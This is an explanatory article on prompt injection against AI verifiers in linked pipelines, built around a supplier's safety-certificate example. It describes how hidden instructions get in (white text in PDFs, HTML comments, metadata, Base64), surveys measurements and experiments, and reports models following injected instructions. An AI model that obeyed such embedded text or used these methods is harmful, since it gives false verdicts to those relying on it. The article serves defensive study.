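# Screening verification requests for hidden instructions: prompt injection in systems of linked AI components

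## Verification requests, prompts and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. Companies now connect several such models in a pipeline, a system in which the output of one AI component becomes the input of another. Many pipelines include a verifier, a component that checks a claim, an answer, a document or a proposed action and returns a verdict. The verifier is often a language model too, and the message it receives is called a verification request. Part of that message usually comes from outside the company, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file, and whoever wrote that part may have put instructions in it.

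Prompt injection is text written to make a model obey it as an instruction when the model should treat it as data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, again ranked prompt injection first in its list of risks for LLM applications in August 2026, although the number of recorded incidents remains fairly low. Verifiers are an obvious target because other components act on their verdicts.

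### A certificate, a claim and a payment

For example, a manufacturer pays a supplier only if the supplier holds a valid safety certificate. A document reader reads the files the supplier uploads, and a claim extractor extracts the claim "this safety certificate is valid until 2027" from them. The verifier compares that claim with the certificate and returns "supported" or "not supported". If the verdict is "supported", a payment component releases the money without any person having looked at the certificate.

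The verification request in this pipeline has four fields:

| Field | Content in the example | Who writes it | What the supplier can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | "This safety certificate is valid until 2027" | The claim extractor | The wording, indirectly, through the documents |
| Evidence | The text of the certificate | Whoever produced the uploaded file | Every word |
| Criteria | Return "supported" only if the certificate gives an expiry date in 2027 | The manufacturer's developers | Nothing |
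| Source | Supplier account, file name, time of upload | Ordinary code in the pipeline | The file name, and any other text that the code copies from the upload |

The supplier can influence every field except the criteria. The claim is the field most likely to mislead a designer, because one of the manufacturer's own components wrote it, but based it on the supplier's documents. The attacker could also be a subcontractor or anyone else who handled the file before the upload, and an honest supplier may pass the tampered file along without noticing.

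### One sequence of text

Code in the pipeline joins the four fields of a verification request into a single string, with labels such as "Evidence" between them. A tokeniser cuts the string into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and computes from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. It produces its verdict as the next few tokens in the sequence.

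*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents a model call as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Nothing in this operation prevents an adversary from putting instructions into d. Labelling the prompt and data does not change this, because the labels are text in the same string. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers on attacks and defences for agents, which are language models that can call software tools. They write that even when separators mark off one input from another, the model processes everything as "a unified semantic sequence", so untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

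The same is true inside the model. As Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, the word "should" has the same embedding whether a developer or an attacker typed it. A model can learn to use a word's position and the words around it as clues to its source, but the supplier also chooses the surrounding words in the certificate.

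Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise several model vendors' documents as a ranking of whose text a model should follow, though the ranking is not an industry standard. The developer's prompt ranks high and the end user's message ranks in the middle. Retrieved documents, uploaded files, messages from other AI components and text quoted inside a user message have no authority. Under this ranking, the verifier should follow the criteria and ignore any instructions in the claim or certificate. Vendors train models to follow such a ranking, and the training has some effect, but it produces only a tendency, which the input format does not enforce. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

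### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Damianakis and Psounis divide what a model reads into a system prompt, a user message and a set of data segments. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and writes the instruction in the user message. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in material that the model reads, such as a document or a web page, and may have no access to the system. If the manufacturer let suppliers type questions to the verifier in a chat window, an instruction typed there would be direct injection. An instruction inside the certificate is indirect, even if the pipeline delivers the whole request as a user message. Under the definition in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the instruction doesn't have to be visible to a person as long as the model parses it, so hidden text in a document counts.

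Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes them by how the application builds its prompt, in definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. An attack is prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself. Damianakis and Psounis make much the same distinction but add that the categories overlap. For instance, text planted in a document can aim to elicit harmful content that the model was trained to refuse.

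The distinction matters for a verifier because the attacker wants an ordinary output, "supported", which is one of the two answers the verifier is meant to give. A model that is very good at refusing requests for dangerous material may still give the wrong answer about a certificate, since nothing in that answer would trigger a refusal.

### Code for an interpreter, language for a model

Embedded instructions can be code meant for an interpreter (a program that executes commands in a formal language) or ordinary language meant for a model. If the payment component pastes the supplier's name into a database query, a fragment of SQL (the standard language for querying databases) in that name can change what the query does. A file name can carry a command for the shell, the program that runs operating-system commands, and a comment field can carry a script that runs when an employee opens the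 request in a browser. A sentence that tells the verifier which verdict to return is harmless in a database but may affect the verdict when the verifier reads it. Whether a piece of text is dangerous therefore depends on which component reads it next, and a check that looks only for code will miss instructions written in plain English.

SQL injection has a good remedy, the parameterised query. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* explains it with a program that looks up an account balance by user name. In the unsafe version, the program appends the visitor's input to the text of the query, and the database parses the result as a whole. A visitor who types characters that close the name early can have the rest of the input parsed as part of the command. In the safe version, the developer writes the query in advance with a placeholder for the name. The program passes the name separately,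 and the database treats it only as a value. If a visitor types SQL, the database searches for a user whose name is that entire string and presumably finds none.

It is roughly accurate to call SQL injection "largely solved" today. Placeholders cannot stand for table names, column names or the sort order, so for these OWASP advises developers to accept only values from a fixed list. The larger difficulty is that developers have to use placeholders. The widely used database MySQL has offered them since 2004, yet in March 2024 CISA (the US cyber-security agency) and the FBI issued *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* after attackers had exploited a SQL injection flaw in a file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. The two agencies also warn against relying on removing suspicious characters from the input instead, because such techniques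 are brittle and attackers can frequently bypass them.

Prompt injection has no equivalent of the placeholder. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), this is because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, whereas natural language has no grammar that would do this, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. The two systems also use data differently. A database can match a name against its records without understanding the name, but the verifier can't do its task without interpreting the certificate, including any sentence in it about renewal, scope or withdrawal.

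Some security specialists think the SQL comparison does harm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, argues that a model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. Engineers who expect an SQL-style fix will, in his view, build systems that depend on one that may never come. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a component with privileges that an attacker without them can trick into acting on the attacker's behalf. That fits the certificate case well, because the verifier in effect has the power to release a payment, and a supplier without that power can use an injection to try to exploit it. David C adds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce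 the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

### The verifier as a function

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a formal description of a model that evaluates something. Stripped of its subscripts it reads

R = P(X, C)

where P is the evaluation function that the model implements, X the material it judges, C the context of the evaluation, which includes the instructions and criteria, and R the result: a score, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. X may hold one item, which the model judges on its own, or several, which it compares. The verifier in the example judges one item at a time and returns a label.

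The claim and the certificate belong to X, and the criteria belong to C. The source field is harder to classify because it can contain parts of both. An account number that the pipeline's own code supplies can safely count as part of C, but a file name that the supplier chose belongs to X. If a designer puts the whole field in C, the supplier can use the file name to inject instructions.

The security requirement is that X may change the verdict only through its merits under C. More precisely, if X and X′ have the same merits under C, then P(X, C) and P(X′, C) should be the same. (Language models can give different answers to the same input, so "the same" means the same probability for each verdict.) Suppose the certificate expired in 2025, so the right verdict is "not supported". If someone adds a sentence to the certificate telling the verifier to approve it, the expiry date and the merits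 are unchanged, so the verdict should not change. If the supplier instead uploads a renewed certificate that runs until 2027, the merits have changed and the verdict should change too.

The requirement is only as precise as C. A criterion such as "the certificate gives an expiry date in 2027" leaves little room for argument about what counts as a merit. If the criterion were "the certificate seems credible", a reassuring paragraph from the supplier might count as one, and it would be hard to distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation.

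The notation P(X, C) is also misleading because it shows X and C as separate arguments of a function. In practice the model receives them joined, as in F(p‖d), and has to infer where one ends and the other starts.

Pant and colleagues claim a proof that no model of this design can do so perfectly. Their property, "Semantic-Faithful Control", is close to the requirement above: decisions such as whether to authorise an action may depend on the task-relevant meaning of untrusted text, but not on irrelevant variation in how someone encoded it. One step of the proof concerns the best possible guess, from the numbers inside the model, at whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the error of that guess is

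½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie inside the model, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best guess is still wrong 1% of the time, and the error reaches zero only if the overlap disappears entirely.

How much the theorem establishes depends on whether there is an overlap. Single words out of context plainly overlap, but this shows little because a model reads words in context. For words in context, the preprint assumes an overlap, citing attacks that have worked on existing models. The theorem also rules out only a perfect guarantee. It doesn't estimate how often a given verifier will fail, which the manufacturer would most like to know. Its practical value is in identifying the systems it doesn't cover, where a mechanism outside the model decides whether an action may go ahead. One such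 mechanism is a policy check, which is ordinary code that applies fixed rules whatever a model has output.

### Where the security check sits

A security check examines a verification request for embedded instructions before anything relies on the verdict. In the example the order of events is:

1. The document reader and the claim extractor process the supplier's files.
2. Code in the pipeline assembles the claim, evidence, criteria and source into a request.
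3. The security check examines the request.
4. The verifier returns its verdict.
5. The payment component acts on the verdict.

Some checks examine how the verifier responds to the request, so they run partly during or after step 4, but all of them must finish before step 5. By the time the check begins, two language models have read the supplier's text, and an instruction in it may have altered the claim itself. If the check is also a language model, it too reads the request as one sequence of text, so an attacker can address instructions to it as easily as to the verifier.

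The verifier decides whether the certificate supports the claim, while the check looks for text in the request intended to influence that decision by other means. A supplier whose certificate is valid until 2027 might still add an instruction to approve it. Conversely, a certificate can contain a legitimate instruction, such as to consult an annex before relying on the expiry date. Wang and colleagues found that existing defences and benchmarks largely overlook work of this type, in which a model is allowed to let what it reads guide what it does. A check that flagged every imperative sentence would block legitimate certificates along with manipulated ones, so it has to judge who each instruction is meant for and what the reader would do by following it.

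## How instructions enter a request and what they do to the verifier

An attacker's text can reach the verifier through what the submitter writes, the evidence, metadata and tool descriptions, or the output of an earlier component. Designers tend to trust these sources in roughly that order, from least to most, so those later in the list often get less scrutiny.

### The entry points

The most obvious way for instructions to enter a request is through the submitter's own text, such as a supplier's covering note or form entries, which the designer knows an outsider wrote. Instructions can also arrive under someone else's name. Search Engine Journal describes research from February 2026 in which Microsoft's security team found 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies, many of them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one of these buttons opens an AI assistant with a message already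 filled in. The message contains the request for a summary that the visitor expects, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant receives all of it as the user's message, which ranks above a document in the vendors' ordering, although the user wrote none of it.

Evidence is harder to guard because the verifier has to read it closely. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports a case from the email-security company Barracuda that resembles the certificate example. An invoice email contained hidden text instructing the summarising AI to add an urgent task to change the vendor's payment details. An employee who trusted the summary would have wired the money to the attacker.

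Metadata includes file names, the author field of a document, and the headers that a web server sends ahead of a page, which browsers process but do not display. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on the web, just over half of them in such headers. Such text can reach the verifier through the source field of a request.

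Tool descriptions pose a similar problem. A verifier that can look up certificate numbers in a registry receives a short description of the registry tool in its prompt, so that it can tell when to call the tool. If an outside company supplies the tool, that company also writes the description, and the pipeline places it next to the developers' criteria. In the notation P(X, C), the company's text enters through C.

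An injection can also arrive in the output of an earlier component, such as the claim that the extractor writes from the supplier's files. An error message that quotes a malformed file likewise repeats whatever the file contained. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates stored text from generated text, for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Of the 12 types of input it lists for such an agent, five carry text that existed before the run, such as files, configuration settings and repository records. The other seven carry text that appears during the run, including program output, logs, error messages and files that the agent itself generated. Like the supplier, the attacker in the tests controls some of this material in advance but can't change the system prompt, the model or the user's message.

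### What a person sees and what a model receives

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page and usually also text that software can extract without drawing anything. The format doesn't guarantee that this text matches what appears on the page. If the supplier adds a sentence to the certificate in white type on a white background, an employee who opens the file sees an empty margin. A simple text extractor discards colour, size and position, so it returns the sentence in the same plain characters as the expiry date, and the verifier can't tell that the sentence was invisible on the page.

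In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) demonstrated the gap in November 2026 with an algebra quiz of five problems and an optional challenge. Howard and his collaborators made two PDFs of the quiz that looked the same on the page, but the extractable text of one contained several additions. These included a sixth algebra problem, a request that any AI solving the quiz identify its provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a phrase from *The Shining* for the solver to reproduce. They gave each file to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

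With the clean file, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered file, both also correctly solved the sixth problem. They ignored the signature request and the film phrase, and neither visibly revealed its model identity. Claude noted in its answer sheet that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes directed at an AI as content, not instructions, but still solved the problem.

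Howard recorded only one run per assistant and file, so the experiment gives no failure rate, but it does show which addition got through. The assistants left out the additions plainly addressed to an AI and accepted the one that looked like schoolwork. The equivalent in a certificate would be a line that looks like another item to verify, and a security check that searches for commands to an AI might well let it through.

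One way to close the gap is to give the model an image of the page. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) hid white text in PDFs and showed the models screenshots of two of the files. None of the models detected the text. This works only against text that a person couldn't see either, so an instruction in ordinary black type still reaches the model.

Web pages offer more places to hide text than PDFs do. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites in spring 2026. Four were in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code that browsers don't show. Three used styling rules to make the text invisible, one used a class normally meant for screen-reader text, one was in a metadata tag, and one was in plain view. Barracuda's list of common methods adds text encoded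 in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen.

The screen-reader case shows why a pipeline that deletes hidden text can lose useful text too. Legitimate websites use the same class for labels that blind visitors need, and legitimate PDFs have text layers for similar reasons. A mismatch between the displayed page and the extracted text is suspicious, but some clean documents will also have one.

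Khodayari and colleagues measured the hiding methods on a larger scale. About 70% of the injections they confirmed were in parts of a page or its headers that a browser never draws. For text in the drawn part, they loaded each page in a browser and inspected the element that contained it. The most frequent concealment was low contrast between text and background, with 2,397 injections, followed by another element covering the text, with 1,860. (Their threshold for low contrast, a ratio below 4.5, will also catch some pale grey text that most people could read with a little effort.)

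They then tested how much the format of the extracted page affects the model. In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised pages containing real injections in four representations, from plain text to markup. Smaller models complied with the injections in up to 8% of cases on plain text. When the representation preserved the structure of the page, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A comment tag signals that the sentence inside it isn't part of the article, and conversion to plain text removes that signal. The document reader in the certificate pipeline may therefore make the verifier's job harder by removing the file's formatting.

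### How common planted instructions are

In April 2026 Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages, for known injection patterns. Software first picked out pages with typical phrases, then Google's model Gemini classified the intent of the suspicious text, and people reviewed what remained. Most of the first matches were false positives, largely research papers, blog posts and security articles that discuss prompt injection. The genuine cases included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. Google found only a few attempts to steal data or delete files, and judged them unsophisticated.

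Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found a 32% relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be from a very small number. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses injections with unusual wording.

Forcepoint published its ten cases in the same week. They were selected as examples, so they don't show how common such attacks are, but some had serious aims. One gave any agent with access to a wallet complete steps for making a $5,000 PayPal payment. Sewani infers from wording shared across several sites that the attackers use organised tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two reports, notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

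In about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl archive, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion addresses, or roughly eight per million. In their study, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. That fits Sewani's idea of shared tools, but people copying a line from one another's websites would produce the same pattern. Many injections were defensive. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Relatively few were meant to influence a judgement, with 502 demanding a positive review and 48 promoting a job candidate.

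*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) applied a prompt injection detector to 196,682 real resumes in two datasets and flagged 2,030, or 1.19% of one dataset and 0.91% of the other. The researchers call this count a conservative lower bound. In their validation, the detector's precision was 86.1%, so about 14% of the resumes it flagged were clean. If that precision holds for the full set, about 280 of the 2,030 are false alarms, and the count is a lower bound only if the detector missed more injections than that.

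A larger correction is needed because, according to Search Engine Journal, more than 90% of these injections contained no explicit instruction. They were blocks of keywords, invisible to a recruiter, that made the candidate look like a better match. The definition of prompt injection used here requires an instruction, so most of them would not count. That leaves fewer than about 200 resumes, or one in a thousand, which is still far more than eight in a million, though the two studies used different methods.

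The keyword writers may have chosen the better tactic. *ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, notes a finding from the resume measurements that invented qualifications can work more reliably than instructions, because many hiring systems first sort a resume into fields such as "education" and "skills", where an invented qualification fits. An instruction to the screener may not fit any field and so be dropped before scoring.

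Search Engine Journal reports that in July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with text in three-point white type scattered through it. The text instructed any AI model that processed the filing to produce output agreeing with the filing. People found the text without using a model, after the court noticed that his filings had more white space than earlier ones. He said he had been auditing whether the court used AI. The judge sanctioned him on August 6, holding that the failure of the attempt "does not excuse its impropriety".

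Attackers have also targeted automated verifiers in commercial use. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* on 3 March 2026. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 documented 22 techniques and what it believes is the first observed case of an injection used to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Like the certificate verifier, an ad reviewer judges material from someone who profits from a favourable verdict.

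The incentive probably explains much of the difference between resumes and ordinary web pages. A job applicant expects a model to judge the resume and benefits directly from a good result, while a typical website owner has little to gain from a model's judgment. If so, the rate for the manufacturer's supplier documents should be closer to the rate for resumes than to the rate for web pages, although nobody appears to have measured it.

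### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

In most of the cases above, the attacker wants a false approval. Barracuda also describes a resume with hidden text telling an AI screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. If the verifier follows such an instruction, its output looks like any other favourable verdict, and the next component has no basis for rejecting it.

False rejection benefits someone other than the person under review. A competitor who handled the certificate could add text that makes the verifier reject it. When a verifier weighs several documents, an injection in one can also make it disregard the others. Khodayari and colleagues found a notice on 540 pages of a single website saying that the page was the authoritative source on its topic and that models should trust no other. A verifier that followed the notice would discard genuine evidence that contradicted the page.

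The injection can also leave the pipeline without a usable verdict. In two of the ten Forcepoint cases, the injection was meant to make the AI refuse to respond, and Sewani points out that this could disable automated moderation or review. If the payment component treats anything other than "not supported" as permission to pay, a refusal releases the payment just as an approval would.

Guo and colleagues found both wrong and unusable answers in one experiment. They gave six models from 2024 and 2025 a PDF containing the question "1+2=?" with four options, of which C was correct. The file began with an instruction to skip the question and give a specified answer, printed in white type in some files and black in others. Five of the specified answers were wrong, and two of these, E and Z, were not among the options. The table shows how often each model gave the specified wrong answer and how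 often it gave no valid choice. In the remaining cases it answered correctly.

| Model | White text: followed | White text: no valid choice | Black text: followed | Black text: no valid choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 5 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 4 of 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
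| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0 |

All six models answered correctly when the file contained no injection, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. GPT-4o even returned E and Z. A verifier with the same weakness could return a label that the payment component has never received.

The last three models in the table reason at length before answering, and Guo and colleagues conclude that such models are robust to white text. DeepSeek-R1's result has another possible explanation, which also fits DeepSeek-V3. An extractor that discards colour turns white text and black text into the same string, so a model that follows only the black version probably never received the white one, perhaps because the service reads an image of the page. In that case the protection came from the document reader and would disappear if that component were replaced. The table gives better evidence of resistance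 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed neither version, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did follow black text on a true-or-false question. Each case has only one recorded answer, so small differences between models mean little.

### Hidden prompts in peer review

Peer review is the best-documented case of people trying to influence a verifier. A reviewer receives a manuscript and returns a recommendation, and some now paste the manuscript into a chatbot and ask it for the review. *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers* (Nair, 2026) recounts that on 1 July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported hidden prompts in 17 preprints from authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. All were on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Zhicheng Lin counted 18 such preprints.

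The authors had typically hidden the text by colouring it white. Lin sorted the prompts into four types, ranging from a bare demand for a positive review to detailed evaluation frameworks. The frameworks are more interesting for anyone designing a check because they look like genuine assessment criteria but lead to a favourable result. The author in effect supplies a replacement for C inside X. A detector that searches for phrases about ignoring earlier instructions would find little in them.

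One author planned to withdraw the affected paper. Another defended the prompt as a honeypot, a trap for reviewers who break the rules by handing their work to an AI. Lin rejected this because the instructions consistently served their authors. He argued that a real trap would contain an instruction not to review the paper, whereas these were instructions to praise it. His reply seems right. A trap also has to leave a trace that its owner can recognise, and a glowing review caused by a hidden prompt looks much like one from a person who admired the paper.

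Conference organisers have since hidden prompts in submissions too, as traps for reviewers who misuse language models. The Transmitter (2026) reports that such prompts caught hundreds of reviewers at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, according to Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, also injected prompts but would not discuss the details, saying that would make them less effective. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Hidden instructions therefore don't always come from a dishonest submitter, and a security check at one of these conferences could flag a paper because of text the organisers had added.

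#### The experiment by Torrielli and colleagues

The largest test of such prompts is by Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*. It appeared first as a preprint and then, in July 2026, in the journal *Scientometrics*. In the published version, as Search Engine Journal describes it, the researchers inserted hidden instructions into 100 real papers and had ChatGPT and Gemini review them. They used five families of instruction and three positions in the document, and repeated each combination five times. The experiment produced 42,000 outputs. (Those factors multiply to only 15,000, so each family presumably contained several instructions.)

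Some of the instructions were meant to make the review more positive or more negative. Others, which the researchers call integrity probes, could be used by an organiser against reviewers who rely on AI without permission. One probe makes the model refuse the task. Another makes it watermark the review invisibly by replacing Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. A third sends the reviewer to an outside web address, so that the organiser learns of the visit.

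Positive steering, forced refusal and redirection each succeeded more than 98% of the time on both systems. The first two correspond to the false approval and the missing verdict described above. The watermark was the hardest instruction to carry out because it requires consistent spelling changes throughout a long text, but it still succeeded in 94.27% of cases on ChatGPT and 88.17% on Gemini.

The preprint, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, gave lower figures. According to its abstract, ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. These are averages over several kinds of instruction, and the two versions may have tested different releases of the products, so the increase doesn't show that the models became more vulnerable. The preprint also found that an instruction near the beginning of a paper had more influence than one further down.

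Two smaller tests also found the reviews easy to influence. *Defenses against LLM prompt injections in academic peer review* used 26 unpublished manuscripts from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and found a significant effect in a controlled experiment with ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, from Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, describes an informal trial with one of the 2025 preprints. Perplexity, an AI search engine, repeated the hidden wording in its review. ChatGPT at first recognised the paper as one of those in the scandal and called the prompt "a significant integrity violation", but after a slight change to the prompt its response became far more enthusiastic. Its initial caution may have depended on having read about that paper.

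These experiments measured the text that a model wrote. An editor normally has several reviews and can overrule them all, but the certificate pipeline has no editor. An attack that succeeded against its verifier 98% of the time would trigger the payment almost as often, unless something else intervened.

### From JudgeDeceiver to current models

JudgeDeceiver, a well-known 2024 attack by Shi and colleagues, targets AI judges that compare several candidate responses. Al Masoud and colleagues, who include it in their survey of attacks on AI judges, describe its aim as making the judge select a response that the attacker has chosen. Shi and colleagues found the text to inject by automated optimisation, in which a program adjusts the wording step by step until the judge picks the attacker's candidate. This takes some expertise and computing power. The peer-review prompts of 2025 and 2026, by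 contrast, were ordinary sentences that any author could have written, and they worked on products in daily use.

JudgeDeceiver is therefore better read as early proof that judges are vulnerable than as a guide to how much effort an attack takes today. When a judge compares submissions, an attacker's advantage also depends on how many others cheat. *ResumeShield* cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion raised a resume's rank when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them cheated, but the advantage collapsed once many did.

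For newer models, the INFUSE benchmark gives the broadest results, though it tests agents, not verifiers. Nguyen and colleagues combined 40 tasks with 56 attacks and ran 19 models without defences, producing 26,220 attacked runs. For each run, they used a language model to judge from the record whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and ordinary code to check for concrete traces such as a changed password file. The table shows the attack success rates for some of the models.

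| Model | Language model's score | Code's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| Average of all 19 | 19.6% | 15.4% |

The low score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is misleading, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. The code can also overcount, since an agent's normal work sometimes leaves a matching trace. Neither column improves steadily with capability. GPT-5 was more vulnerable than the much smaller GPT-5-Nano, at 8.4%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-5 often mistook injected instructions in files and tool outputs for legitimate steps of the task and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's request in 94.3% of the attacked runs. Open refusal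 was rare, at 1% or less for every model.

GPT-4o-mini, which produced the scores above, is itself a verifier. Nguyen and colleagues had people label 219 runs without seeing the model's answers. GPT-4o-mini caught only 60% of the runs that people judged compromised, while a majority vote of three models from different companies caught 95%. The gap may be smaller in the full collection, because the researchers deliberately included many disputed runs in the sample. If GPT-4o-mini also missed compromises elsewhere, the average of 19.6% is more likely too low than too high.

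The success rates in this section range from under 1% to more than 98%, and the age of the models explains little of that range. How well the injection fits the model's task probably explains more. The most common injection that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web asks the model for random numbers, which are clearly out of place in a summary. The INFUSE attacks ask for harmful but technical actions during a technical job. The peer-review prompts ask for a favourable review from a model that is already writing a review. A verifier is like the reviewer, because the attacker wants one of the answers it already has to choose between.

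The software around the model also affects whether an injection succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded in their simple test program and repeated them with the same models in two commercial coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. A manufacturer that looks up its verifier's model in a published table therefore won't learn much about its own pipeline, and would do better to test the verifier within that pipeline, using injections written for certificates.

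## How an injection spreads through a chain of AI components

Take the expired certificate again, this time with an invisible sentence telling any AI that checks the document to treat it as valid until 2027. If every component gives way, events run like this:

1. The document reader turns the file into text and repeats the added sentence along with the rest.
2. The claim extractor reads that text, follows the sentence and writes the claim "This safety certificate is valid until 2027".
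3. The verifier receives the claim and the certificate text, follows the same sentence and returns "supported".
4. The payment component receives the word "supported" and releases the money.

The reader's job is to reproduce the text, so it made no error in the ordinary sense. But repeating the sentence changed who appears to have written it. The sentence began in a supplier's file and reached the extractor in the output of one of the manufacturer's own components. By step 3, the extractor has rephrased the content as its own claim, and nothing in the text shows where it came from.

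In step 4 the message contains no instruction at all. The payment component may be ordinary code that no injection could affect, and it still pays. An injection can therefore spread as text, when a component copies it into its output, or as an effect, when a component obeys it and passes on the result. A check can in principle find copied text wherever it looks, but to find the effect it would have to compare the verdict with the certificate again. (A false statement that contains no instruction can travel in the same way as an effect.)

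The extractor and the verifier read the same sentence and may well run on the same model, so whatever misleads one will often mislead the other. The second model may therefore add little protection. If each model followed the sentence 20% of the time, independently of the other, both would follow it in only 4% of cases. Because they are likely to fail together, the joint rate could be close to 20%.

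### The confused deputy

When the supplier gets the payment component to release money on a false claim, that component is a confused deputy, a term David C applied to language models. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run it and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and named it as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

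Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, but no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The code was correct when written and became unsafe only when Tymshare added the permission. In his view, a list of forbidden file names would have been a poor fix because the directory held other sensitive files, new ones would keep appearing, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. He prefers capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

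Capabilities would partly protect the manufacturer. It could issue one that covers a single invoice, a fixed amount and this supplier's bank account, and then no injection could send the money elsewhere. But the manufacturer could still pay on an expired certificate, because it wants the supplier's documents to trigger a payment when they are in order. The supplier is entitled to request that payment, and the deception is about whether the certificate is still valid.

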